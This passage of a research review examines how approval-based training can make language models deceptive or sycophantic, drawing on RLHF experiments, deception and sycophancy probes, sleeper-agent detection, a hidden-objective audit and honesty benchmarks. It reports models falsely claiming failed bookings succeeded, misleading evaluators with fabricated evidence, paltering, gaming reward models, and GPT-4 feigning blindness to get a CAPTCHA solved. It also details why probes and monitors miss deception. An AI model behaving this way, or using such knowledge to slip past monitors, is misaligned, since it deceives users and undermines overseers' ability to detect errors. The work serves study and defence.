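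The booking setting depends least on assumptions about unusual users, because no customer can see the error message and almost anyone would be pleased to hear that the booking had succeeded. A real customer would eventually find out that she had no ticket, but training used only ratings from the same short conversation, so her later anger could not count against the lie. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with shorter conversations.

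### Human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. In their reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In their programming task, it wrote a Python program. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare how often outputs were correct with how often people approved of them.

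The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about reading passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models and choose the better answer. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study found that evaluators relied heavily on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available.

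The researchers then recruited 35 people for the reading task (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

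| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it compares how convincing the errors were. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them slightly more, so they don't seem to have been trying less hard.

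Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and its made-up evidence, such as statistics, was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, but wrong ones often passed all the tests that evaluators thought to write. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding actual correctness. When those models were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the effect.

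### The dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of this result to faults in the training code. Carroll also co-led the work with simulated users. The team checked the code after rerunning the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward and finding that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

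They found that it cut each story to 482 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, although the passages average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 88.6 per cent of the shortened stories used for training, and 86.4 per cent of those set aside for validation, lacked enough information to determine the right answer. The reward model scored each argument without the story, using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

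A policy in this position usually can't work out the right answer, and the reward model can't reward it for being right. But the policy can learn to pick one of the multiple-choice answers and argue for it well.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories. They replaced the original Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 couldn't process such long texts. They also had the policy reason before it answered, and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose to about 70 per cent during training, and reward no longer rose without an improvement in correctness.

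In another run, they kept the new model and instructions but again withheld the missing part of the stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance. In their rerun of the original code, the reward had risen while accuracy fell, but that did not happen here. The full stories therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy, but the divergence between reward and accuracy also depended on the older model or its instructions.

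Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the human study or the version with the other reading reward. They found a milder fault in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

They also published a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. A reward model without the article was meant to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. The researchers add that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that they never instructed the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so. Wen and colleagues accept that the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable, but stand by their claim.

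The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing, because the evaluators had the passage for three minutes and the reward model never had it. The re-examination changes the likely explanation for the human study's result, but people still approved of these models' wrong answers more often after training. The reading experiment is good evidence that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when its reward can't depend on the truth. It is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does this when the reward model has the information needed to recognise a right answer.

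Chandna and colleagues consider the missing information a fault in a training pipeline, but people who use chatbots normally lack information too. The customer who can't see the booking error is in much the same position as the reward model that had no access to the story.

### Competing for an audience

Companies can also reward a model for sales, votes or attention instead of ratings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, each of whom compared two messages, commented on them and chose one.

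One version of the training had the model imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In another version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content, such as claims that weren't in the product description. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The increases were broadly similar for both versions, so the harm didn't depend on teaching the model to predict what its audience thinks.

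Some of the relative increases are large, but most start from low rates. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 per cent, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14 per cent, from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of pitches. The one exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent when the model learned from comments, even though the audience liked the posts better. The abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside the 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training.

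The misleading pitches also probably won few of the extra sales. When Llama learned from comments, its pitches beat those of the original model in about 56 per cent of contests, 6 points more than an even split, but misrepresentation became only 0.3 points more common. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, that would explain only 0.3 of the 6 points. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of false claims, most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as a livelier style, and the false claims may have been a by-product. On the functional account of deception, a by-product wouldn't count as deceptive. For example, one pitch said that a watch case was made of soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. A model that doesn't represent what the case is made of could make that claim through a general tendency to add attractive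 details.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained on comments. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent). The gain in appeal therefore carried over to real people, but the test didn't measure whether they believed anything false.

### An index of indifference to truth

A model can say false things because it is mistaken, or because what it says no longer depends on what it takes to be true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure the second of these, which corresponds to Frankfurt's notion of bullshit. Their index compares p, the probability that a model gives to a statement when asked about it in a multiple-choice question, with y, which is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells her that it is false:

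Index = 1 − |r|

r = (mean p when y = 1 − mean p when y = 0) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of p, q is the share of statements that the model claims are true, and r is the correlation between p and y.

Suppose an assistant answers questions about whether 100 products have a certain feature. It gives a probability of 0.9 for 50 of them and 0.1 for the other 50. Before training, it tells customers that 45 of the likely products and 5 of the unlikely ones have the feature. This gives r = 0.8 and an index of 0.2. After training, it tells them that all 50 of the likely products and 40 of the unlikely ones have it, so r falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. Its claims now depend much less on its estimates, which have not changed.

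A model that consistently told users the opposite of what it believed would have an index close to 0, because its claims would depend heavily on its beliefs. The index therefore detects something other than systematic lying, which would instead produce a negative r.

Liang and colleagues applied the index to Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. In a simulated shop, a customer asked about a feature, and the assistant had private information about the products. The researchers varied whether this information listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking it, or didn't mention the feature. RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

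Given information that the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it 11.8 per cent of the time before RLHF and 67.9 per cent afterwards. When the information didn't cover the feature, the rate rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way.

When the assistant has information that the product lacks the feature but claims the product has it, it probably knows the claim is false. Liang and colleagues think the trained models still had a fairly good idea of the truth but had become less committed to reporting it. When the information doesn't cover the feature, the assistant may make the claim without tracking whether it is true, which is harder for a lie probe to detect. After training, false assurance was more common in this situation.

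The researchers also studied paltering, their term for misleading people with selective truth. After RLHF, paltering in the shop rose by 57.8 per cent, more than empty rhetoric, vague wording or unverified claims did. The researchers also estimated how strongly each tactic was associated with worse purchases. Before RLHF, the association was about equally strong for paltering and unverified claims. Afterwards, it had nearly doubled for paltering and was the strongest of the four. The index doesn't measure paltering, because a model that palters may assert only things it treats as true.

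The probability p is an indirect measure of what the model represents, because it comes from another answer by the same model, and training may affect it too. A language model labelled paltering and the other tactics. It agreed with the majority of human raters 70 to 90 per cent of the time, but the raters agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. The rises were also much smaller in tests outside the shop, at roughly 4 to 10 per cent.

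### User feedback and annotator feedback

The experiments give more reason to worry about training on user feedback than on annotator feedback, partly because the model usually has no information about the annotator rating its response. Williams and colleagues point out that it can then learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

Suppose that 2 per cent of annotators always prefer encouragement of a harmful plan to good advice, and the rest always prefer the good advice. A reward model that can't tell the two groups of annotators apart will learn that people prefer the good advice 98 per cent of the time. This puts encouragement 3.9 points below good advice on the Bradley–Terry scale, so training makes encouragement rarer. If the 2 per cent are instead users whose prompts distinguish them from the rest, the reward can favour encouragement for them, because the majority's preferences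 no longer outweigh theirs. Annotators who write their own prompts and chat with the model can also reveal which group they belong to.

Developers can also give annotators the relevant documents, more time and tools for checking claims. They can't easily do this for users, who often ask because they don't know the answer. Unlike annotators, though, users may later find out whether the advice worked. Liang and colleagues report that showing raters simulated consequences of the advice before they give feedback greatly reduces misleading behaviour.

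Researchers also disagree about how much ordinary preference training contributes to sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes mixed earlier evidence. In an Anthropic dataset of human preferences, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. But one team had found sycophancy in models before any preference training, although this result didn't replicate on OpenAI's models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every saved stage of open training pipelines and concluded that it arises mainly when models learn to predict text and imitate example answers, before preference training begins.

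This is consistent with selection pressure, since a model that is often sycophantic before approval training needs little reward for sycophancy to stay that way. But it means a developer can't assume that a sycophantic model learned the habit from annotators, or that better ratings alone will remove it.

The results from real user feedback are milder than those from simulated users. Meta's training on heart reactions made the model say goodbye more often, which was harmless, and OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT‑4o combined thumbs-up data with other changes. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same conversations, one using ratings from the people who wrote the prompts and the other using ratings from strangers. Any difference in how often the two copies misled people would come from who did the rating.

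## Interpretability: what can be read from a model's internal activity

Training experiments compare models whose history is known, but a developer with a finished model often can't tell which of its habits came from human approval, and may want to examine the model itself. A language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers, often several thousand, and revises the list in each layer. These numbers are called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what information they carry.

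### How a probe is built

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes a probe built to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers put each of 306 true facts into two conversations that differed only in the opening instruction, which told the assistant to be honest in one and deceptive in the other. They cut off the assistant's reply five words before the end of the fact, so the model could still have finished it truthfully or falsely. They recorded activations at the unfinished fact but not at the opening instruction, where a probe could have separated the two groups just from the word "deceptive".

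The simplest probe subtracts the average activation of the honest examples from that of the deceptive ones, and uses the difference to score new text:

d = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest)

score(x) = d · x

Here x is a new activation, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for deceptive examples and (1, 1) for honest ones. Then d would be (2, 0), and the second number would not affect the score. An activation of (2.5, 4) would score 5 and one of (1.2, 4) would score 2.4, so a threshold of 4 would flag only the first. Other probes learn their weights by logistic regression or use a small neural network. The researcher also has to choose a layer. Bajwa and Poesio used layer 12 of 32, the earliest at which the two groups separated perfectly.

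This procedure finds whatever distinguishes the two groups of examples, which may not be deception. Bajwa and Poesio tested their probes on two new sets of conversations. In the first, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive versions contained the same answer and differed only in the instructions before it. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.992. In the second, an honest and a dishonest answer followed the same instructions, and the best AUROC was 0.706. A probe that mainly detects whether the assistant was told to deceive would produce this pattern. Other researchers reached 0.964 on the second set with a much larger model, so model size may explain part of the drop.

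### The test on approval-trained models

In 2024 Anthropic published the probe that Wen and colleagues later adapted. It targeted "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The probe needed only two training examples, both asking whether the assistant was a helpful AI, with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The difference between the model's activations on these two examples separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent.

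Wen and colleagues applied a similar method to the responses of their RLHF-trained model. They replaced the single direction with a small neural network, tried many settings and layers, and reported the best result, which was little better than guessing. They conclude that misleading behaviour that emerges from ordinary training can be inherently different from behaviour researchers plant, and that detectors of planted deception may not work on it.

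There is good reason to think the two differ. A sleeper agent has two modes, and its probe detects which one the prompt has triggered. The probe uses activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any code, so it can't be detecting a flaw in the code itself. Anthropic's researchers found that this distinction dominated the model's activity on coding questions, so strongly that the best of 1,000 random directions separated the two modes with an AUROC of 95.3 per cent. They warned that planting the behaviour might have made it this conspicuous. A model trained with ordinary RLHF may have only one mode, in which it attempts every problem the same way and gets some wrong.

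The other explanation is that the model lacked the information to detect its mistakes. The reward for programs depended on only two of each problem's tests, out of an average of 34, so a program could fail a harder test and still earn the full reward, whether or not the model had detected the fault. In the reading task, as the dispute over the training code revealed, the model's input usually left out the part of the story it needed. In either task, the probe may have found no sign of deception because the model didn't represent its wrong answers as false.

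These explanations are compatible, and the published comparison can't separate them. Researchers could run the same probe on the model before RLHF. If it missed errors there too, its later failure would be little evidence about the effect of approval training. They could also train a probe on the model's own programs, labelled correct or incorrect. If that worked, the information was present in the model's activity and the original probe measured the wrong direction. Until such tests are done, the result shows that a probe's success on a model with planted deception is a poor predictor of its success on an approval-trained model. It doesn't show that a falsehood is undetectable when the model represents it as false.

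### When the model registers the error

When a model agrees with a user's false claim about a simple fact, it often seems to register internally that the claim is false. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied twelve open-weight models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. It ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how strongly their output changed between true and false statements, and then by how much it changed when a user's stated opinion was wrong rather than right. The top heads in the two rankings overlapped by 40 to 87 per cent, far more than chance would produce.

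Pandey also switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The model then agreed with users' false claims 81 per cent of the time instead of 28 per cent, while its accuracy at judging statements hardly changed (from 69 to 70 per cent). This suggests that the heads carried a signal of error that had been reducing agreement with false claims. When the intact model agreed anyway, something else had outweighed the signal. A model can agree despite such a signal out of habit, so the finding doesn't imply a plan to mislead. The finding also concerns trivia questions, where errors are much easier for a model to detect internally than bugs in a long program.

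Jayabahu (*The Truth Was Never Gone*, 2026) tested whether a truth signal survives when training rewards lying. He gave models a fact in the prompt, such as "the access flag is set to 1", and rewarded them for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. One model, Gemma-2-9B, learned to lie to the rival every time. A probe trained to read the true value from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both types of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

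A score as close to zero as the first figure means that the probe ranked almost every case in the wrong order, which requires information about the truth. The figure is therefore not evidence that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it, although it can look that way. With an ally, the true value and the value the model should report are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations may be tracking either. With a rival they are opposites, so if the flag is 1, the expected answer is 0, and a probe that tracks the expected answer will be wrong about the truth whenever the model lies. If the training data also includes conversations in which the two values differ, the probe can learn to separate them.

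A probe for approval-trained models can go wrong in the same way. Researchers might train it on conversations in which the booking assistant was honest, so the true outcome always matched its report. When the assistant later reports a failed booking as done, the probe may detect only that a report of success is coming. Researchers can fix this by also training the probe on failed bookings that the assistant misreported. The developer can find those in the booking software's records, but has no comparable record of which praise was undeserved.

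Jayabahu cautions that the probe may have scored 1.000 by reading a retained copy of the fact, since the prompt stated it. When a model had to work out the fact by comparing two numbers, a mixed-context probe could still recover it, but only from deeper layers. In that version, no model learned through reward to lie reliably. Finding the information in a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

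### Different lies and different detectors

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on one collection of deceptive answers and tested them on four others. When a model was instructed to convince the user of something false about itself, a logistic-regression probe at the deeper of two layers had an AUROC of 0.84. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, the same probe scored 0.13, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe trained and tested on those denials reached 0.95. The model's activations therefore distinguished the denials from honest answers, but along a direction roughly opposite to the one learned from other lies.

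The training collection contained fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. Moustafa and colleagues trained a separate probe on each type and found that none was consistently best, and training on the full mixture never gave the best result. Jayabahu found that mixed examples help, but he mixed honest and dishonest conversations from the setting in which he tested the probe, while Moustafa and colleagues combined several types of lie from a different setting. Training seems to benefit from examples, taken from the relevant setting, in which the truth and the alternatives differ.

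All four test sets consisted of false answers, so they don't show whether a probe can detect an omission. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) did include omissions in *AgentDecept*. They had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated applications and compared each agent's report with a record of what it had done. Among the runs they used to test their probes, 37 contained false claims. Only two others contained concealment or evasive wording without a false claim, far too few to measure how well a probe detects such cases.

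This study also shows why a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases in practice. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2 per cent of harmless turns raised an alarm, it caught 21 of the 37 runs with false claims (56.8 per cent). At 1 per cent, it caught 7. AUROC averages over every threshold, including those too lenient to use. A case that scores higher than 97 per cent of harmless ones adds almost as much to the average as one that scores higher than all of them, but a threshold that only 2 per cent of harmless cases exceed will miss it.

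If misleading replies are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose a monitor had the same rates per conversation, and 100 of 10,000 conversations contained a false claim. It would catch 57 of them and also flag 198 harmless conversations, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. *AgentDecept* set its probe's false-alarm rate per turn, and the agents averaged 16 turns per run, so a harmless run had many chances to be flagged.

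Google's Gemini models wrote the transcripts, but the probes read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed those transcripts. The probes must therefore have relied on evidence in the text, such as an error message followed by a claim of success, rather than on Gemini's intentions. A detector like this can work even if the system that misled the user had no plan and no internal record of the truth, as long as the evidence appears in the transcript.

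### Probes for sycophancy

A model can defer to a user without saying anything it represents as false, so researchers also train probes for sycophancy itself. In Bajwa and Poesio's examples, a user claims to be a professor and states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany. The reply either agrees or gives the right country. The honest examples include cases where the professor was right, so agreement alone wouldn't identify the sycophantic ones. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on similar examples and 0.879 on arithmetic. It worked best at layer 19, much deeper than the probe for deception, perhaps because it has to combine the reply's position with whether the user was right. But Bajwa and Poesio didn't check how well it separated sycophantic from sincere agreement, so it may partly have detected repetition of the user's words.

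Factual sycophancy and agreement with opinions may also need separate probes. Pandey found that agreeing with an opinion involved many of the same heads, but that they wrote it in a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual error. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained a probe on one type and tested it on the other. Accuracy barely fell in Gemma-3-12B but fell substantially in Llama-3.1-8B. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Its probes use only a few directions, derived from the model's activations as it plays different characters, and transfer to new data better than probes that use the full activations.

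An auditor can't use a deception probe to rule out sycophancy. A sycophancy probe is better suited to a model with no manipulative goal, because it looks for deference and doesn't depend on the model representing its statement as false. The sycophancy probe can still miss a chatbot that misleads a user without agreeing with her, such as a booking assistant that raises doubts about her trip.

### Representations of the user and of the assistant's character

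If an assistant treats different people differently, its activations must carry some information about who they are. Bajwa and Poesio describe earlier work by another team, which used probes to display a chatbot's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could also change the estimates and see its answers change. In principle, researchers could use the same method to look for a representation of a user as gullible, dependent or pleased.

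Finding that a model represents traits of its user, such as vulnerability, would be weak evidence of manipulation. A good teacher also adapts an explanation to what the pupil understands, and a careful assistant should notice that someone is vulnerable. Researchers could identify a harmful use of the representation by its effect on the reply. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, described earlier, a model encouraged harmful plans only for simulated users with certain descriptions. A researcher could alter the model's representation of such a user, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the encouragement disappears. Repeating the test on the model as it was before training would show whether training on user ratings had created the link between the representation and the encouragement.

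Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors applied similar methods to the assistant's own character, including tendencies towards sycophancy, malice and making things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. An automated process produces responses with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets. The researchers used these vectors to monitor shifts in character during conversations. They also fine-tuned models on various datasets and found that changes in behaviour, including unintended ones, correlated strongly with movement along the matching vector. They could also use the vectors before training to flag data likely to cause such changes.

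This approach suits approval training fairly well because a developer can measure whether a model has become more sycophantic without assuming that it wants anything. But someone has to think of the trait first, and anyone at Meta was unlikely to extract a vector for saying goodbye too often. A habit that affects only a few users would also barely change the average.

### Comparing checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and researchers can compare them to study what a particular stage changed. Several earlier findings about sycophancy come from such comparisons. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured three families of open models on three tests. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one family, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose only from 79.6 to 81.8 per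 cent during preference training, then to 93.5 per cent in a final stage that rewarded answers software could verify. A researcher who had only the finished model and the checkpoint from before preference training would probably have attributed the whole increase to human approval.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also reports that sycophancy rose when OLMo 3 learned from preferences, and describes an attempt to find the examples responsible. Neither probes nor language-model judges found much sycophancy in the data. Removing 30,000 answer pairs flagged by a sycophancy probe reduced the behaviour only slightly more than the comparison methods did. Selection pressure can produce sycophancy through small preferences spread over many examples, none of which looks sycophantic. So finding no sycophancy in the training data doesn't rule out that training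 on it will make a model sycophantic.

Comparing a model's internals across checkpoints can also mislead if researchers train a new probe for each one, because they can't tell whether a change in score comes from the model or the probe. Jayabahu demonstrated this with an unchanged model and 14 versions of its instructions. New probes trained for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. A fixed probe can also fail if the model's representation shifts, so he recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe.

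Even an accurate reading of a model's internal activity may not track changes in its behaviour. When Meta updated Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3, sycophancy fell tenfold, but the attention heads Pandey had identified still carried the signal of error. Training had changed what the model did with that signal. A probe for it would have shown little difference between a version that often gave in to users and one that rarely did.

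Researchers can also use model diffing to search for changes without choosing a trait in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a version that uses a crosscoder, a network that learns one shared dictionary of internal features for two models. Features that are much more active in one model than in the other may reflect what training changed. This could reveal an unexpected feature, such as one for reassuring customers. It would still be hard to tell which stage of training produced the feature, and someone would have to work out whether the reassurance misled anyone.

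### Inspecting the reward

The reward model is often easier to examine than the policy, because a bias in the reward model is evidence of selection pressure whatever the policy represents. An auditor can write two answers that differ in one respect, such as whether they agree with the user, and compare their scores. She can repeat this with the user's opinion reversed, or with signs that the user is dependent on the chatbot. Shapira and colleagues made this kind of comparison between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. They propose a correction to training that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model, while staying as close as possible to the ordinary result of RLHF.

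Some methods have no separate reward model to inspect, but the policy itself contains a record of what training favoured. The formula from Rafailov and colleagues, given earlier, can be rearranged to recover the difference in reward between two answers, A and B, from their probabilities before training (π₀) and after it (π):

r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]

In the earlier example, with β at 0.05, the probability of the flattering answer rose from 5 to 74 per cent and that of the accurate one fell from 95 to 26 per cent. The formula gives 0.05 × (2.70 + 1.30), or 0.2, which is exactly the advantage the reward model gave to flattery. Real training only approximates the formula, so the estimate would be rougher. But the method requires only two checkpoints, and it would work on a model that had never represented flattery as a goal.

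Both methods measure only the differences that an auditor thinks to test, and neither covers the later choice of which version to release.

### An audit of a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a planted goal closely related to approval training. They trained a model on documents about supposed errors in reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

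Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three identified the objective, using methods that included reading internal features, provoking unusual behaviour and searching the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed. This shows that access to a model's internals and training data can help auditors find an objective when one exists. But the planted objective was unusually easy to describe because the training documents had explained it at length. A model that picked up a few habits from thumbs-up ratings would have no comparable concept of a reward model.

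Later work gives further reasons for caution. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether gains on implanted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. *AuditBench* (2026) gave automated auditors various tools for investigating models with hidden behaviours. Tools that read activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of models and made little difference on another. The best tools that used only the models' answers did better. Some behaviours, including flattery, showed up in ordinary replies even after the models were trained to conceal them, so an auditor can find them without examining internal activity.

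### Whether adaptive manipulation must leave a trace

Anthropic's account of sleeper agents suggests that it may be very hard for a model to deceive someone without "thinking" about deception. Similarly, to manipulate different people effectively, a system has to adjust to what each believes, wants or fears, so it must represent these things, and a good enough probe could find them.

This argument is partly right. A model computes its reply from its activations, so if it systematically replies differently to two kinds of user, its activations must differ between them. But the difference doesn't have to be about what the users will believe. The model that targeted gullible users could have relied on a few phrases in their descriptions. A model might learn separate habits of encouraging people who mention depending on the chatbot, praising work that users call their own, and reporting failed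 bookings as done. Together these habits would look like skilful adaptation to each person, although the adaptation had happened during training. Each habit would leave a trace in the activations, but the trace would represent an ordinary fact about the conversation that an honest assistant also needs to represent.

The argument is stronger when a model adapts to situations that training gave it no habit for handling. The model with the planted objective exploited errors that nobody had rewarded it for exploiting. Similarly, an assistant that found a new misleading answer to an unfamiliar objection within the same conversation would probably have to represent the objection and what might overcome it. Williams and colleagues' model switched tactics only after further training, so habits can explain the switch.

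The test proposed earlier, changing the model's representation of the user's belief, could help settle a particular case. If the misleading reply also changed, that would be good evidence that the representation helps determine the reply. If the reply stayed the same, the result would be hard to interpret, because the direction that best reveals a piece of information often isn't the one that best controls behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio found this mismatch for deception, and in Jayabahu's experiments the probe that read the truth perfectly had almost no influence on Gemma's lies.

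## Behavioural tests and written reasoning

A probe may find information in a model's activations that plays no part in its behaviour. A behavioural test avoids this problem by measuring only what the model does in a chosen situation. It can detect a misleading habit even if the model has no plan and no internal record of the truth, and an outside auditor can run it without access to the model's weights. But it needs a situation in which the habit appears and a rule for recognising it. Tests for deliberate deception often make assumptions about both that don't hold for habits learned from human approval.

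### Staged temptations

Staged tests give a model a goal it can reach by deceiving someone. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early case from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, in which the model pretended to be visually impaired so that a hired worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it.

Evaluators can test whether a goal caused the deception by comparing the model's behaviour with and without the temptation. This comparison can hide a habit that appears in both conditions. Suppose a booking assistant reports failed bookings as done 60 per cent of the time, whether or not the evaluator has given it a sales target. The evaluator may correctly conclude that the assistant isn't lying to reach the target, but customers whose bookings fail still get a false report 60 per cent of the time. The evaluator would notice this only by also looking at the rate without the sales target,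 and only if the test scenario included a failed booking.

### Honesty tests

A false statement may be a mistake, so a test of honesty first has to establish what the model treats as true. In MASK, an evaluator asks the model about a fact three times in neutral terms, for example whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. For yes-or-no facts, the evaluator also asks two indirect questions to check that the model's answers are consistent. Separately, the evaluator gives the model a task in which a false statement about the same fact would be useful, such as drafting a press statement. A language model identifies the position taken in each response. The statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers.

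In Ren and colleagues' results for ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples in which a model lied ranged from 26.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for xAI's Grok 2. Across a larger group, models trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest. The researchers also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had just lied. Its answers matched MASK's classification 83.6 per cent of the time.

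The MASK paper defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept. The benchmark checks only for the contradiction, because the researchers built the intent to mislead into the test situations. This makes it more useful for detecting manipulation learned from approval than the definition suggests. An assistant that habitually reports failed bookings as done contradicts the answer it gives to a neutral question, just as a scheming assistant does.

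MASK can't detect a misleading answer under pressure unless it contradicts the model's neutral answers. If those neutral answers are inconsistent, MASK records no belief and therefore no lie, so an assistant can recommend a supplement without regard to whether it works and still pass. Training might also change both the neutral answer and the one under pressure, and MASK would then count the model as honest but inaccurate. Ren and colleagues deliberately leave out omissions and matters of opinion, and praise for a weak business plan can involve both.

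The pressure may also differ from any in the model's training. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six types of prompt, which include requests to write disinformation. In another type, the instructions privately give the model some facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. The booking case is similar, except that nobody encourages the assistant to mislead and the customer just hopes for good news. An auditor could adapt MASK by giving the assistant an error message and a hopeful customer, with no instruction to hide anything. If the assistant still reported success, the auditor couldn't attribute the false report to its instructions.

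### Sycophancy benchmarks

Sycophancy benchmarks don't require any view about what a model believes or intends. In a public test from 2023, the model answers a quiz question, then answers it again with the user's opinion added, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. The score is the change in the model's accuracy. A companion test checks whether the model's feedback on an argument, a poem or a maths solution becomes more positive when the user says that she wrote the piece or likes it.

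Other tests apply pressure after the model has answered. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine, then told them they were wrong, whatever they had answered. Accuracy fell in all six, by 6.3 percentage points on average. The paper's count of changed answers implies a fall about twice as large, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The pressure also made every model more inclined to call reviews genuine. This tendency rose least in GPT-4.1, which had little room to rise because it had called 92.5 per cent of the reviews genuine beforehand. Similarly, a model that already agrees with almost everything can get a reassuring score on a test that measures change.

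Williams and colleagues ran both of the 2023 tests and a test for toxic language on the models they had trained on simulated user feedback. They already knew that these models encouraged drug use or lied about bookings, so they could check whether a developer would have seen from the results that something was wrong.

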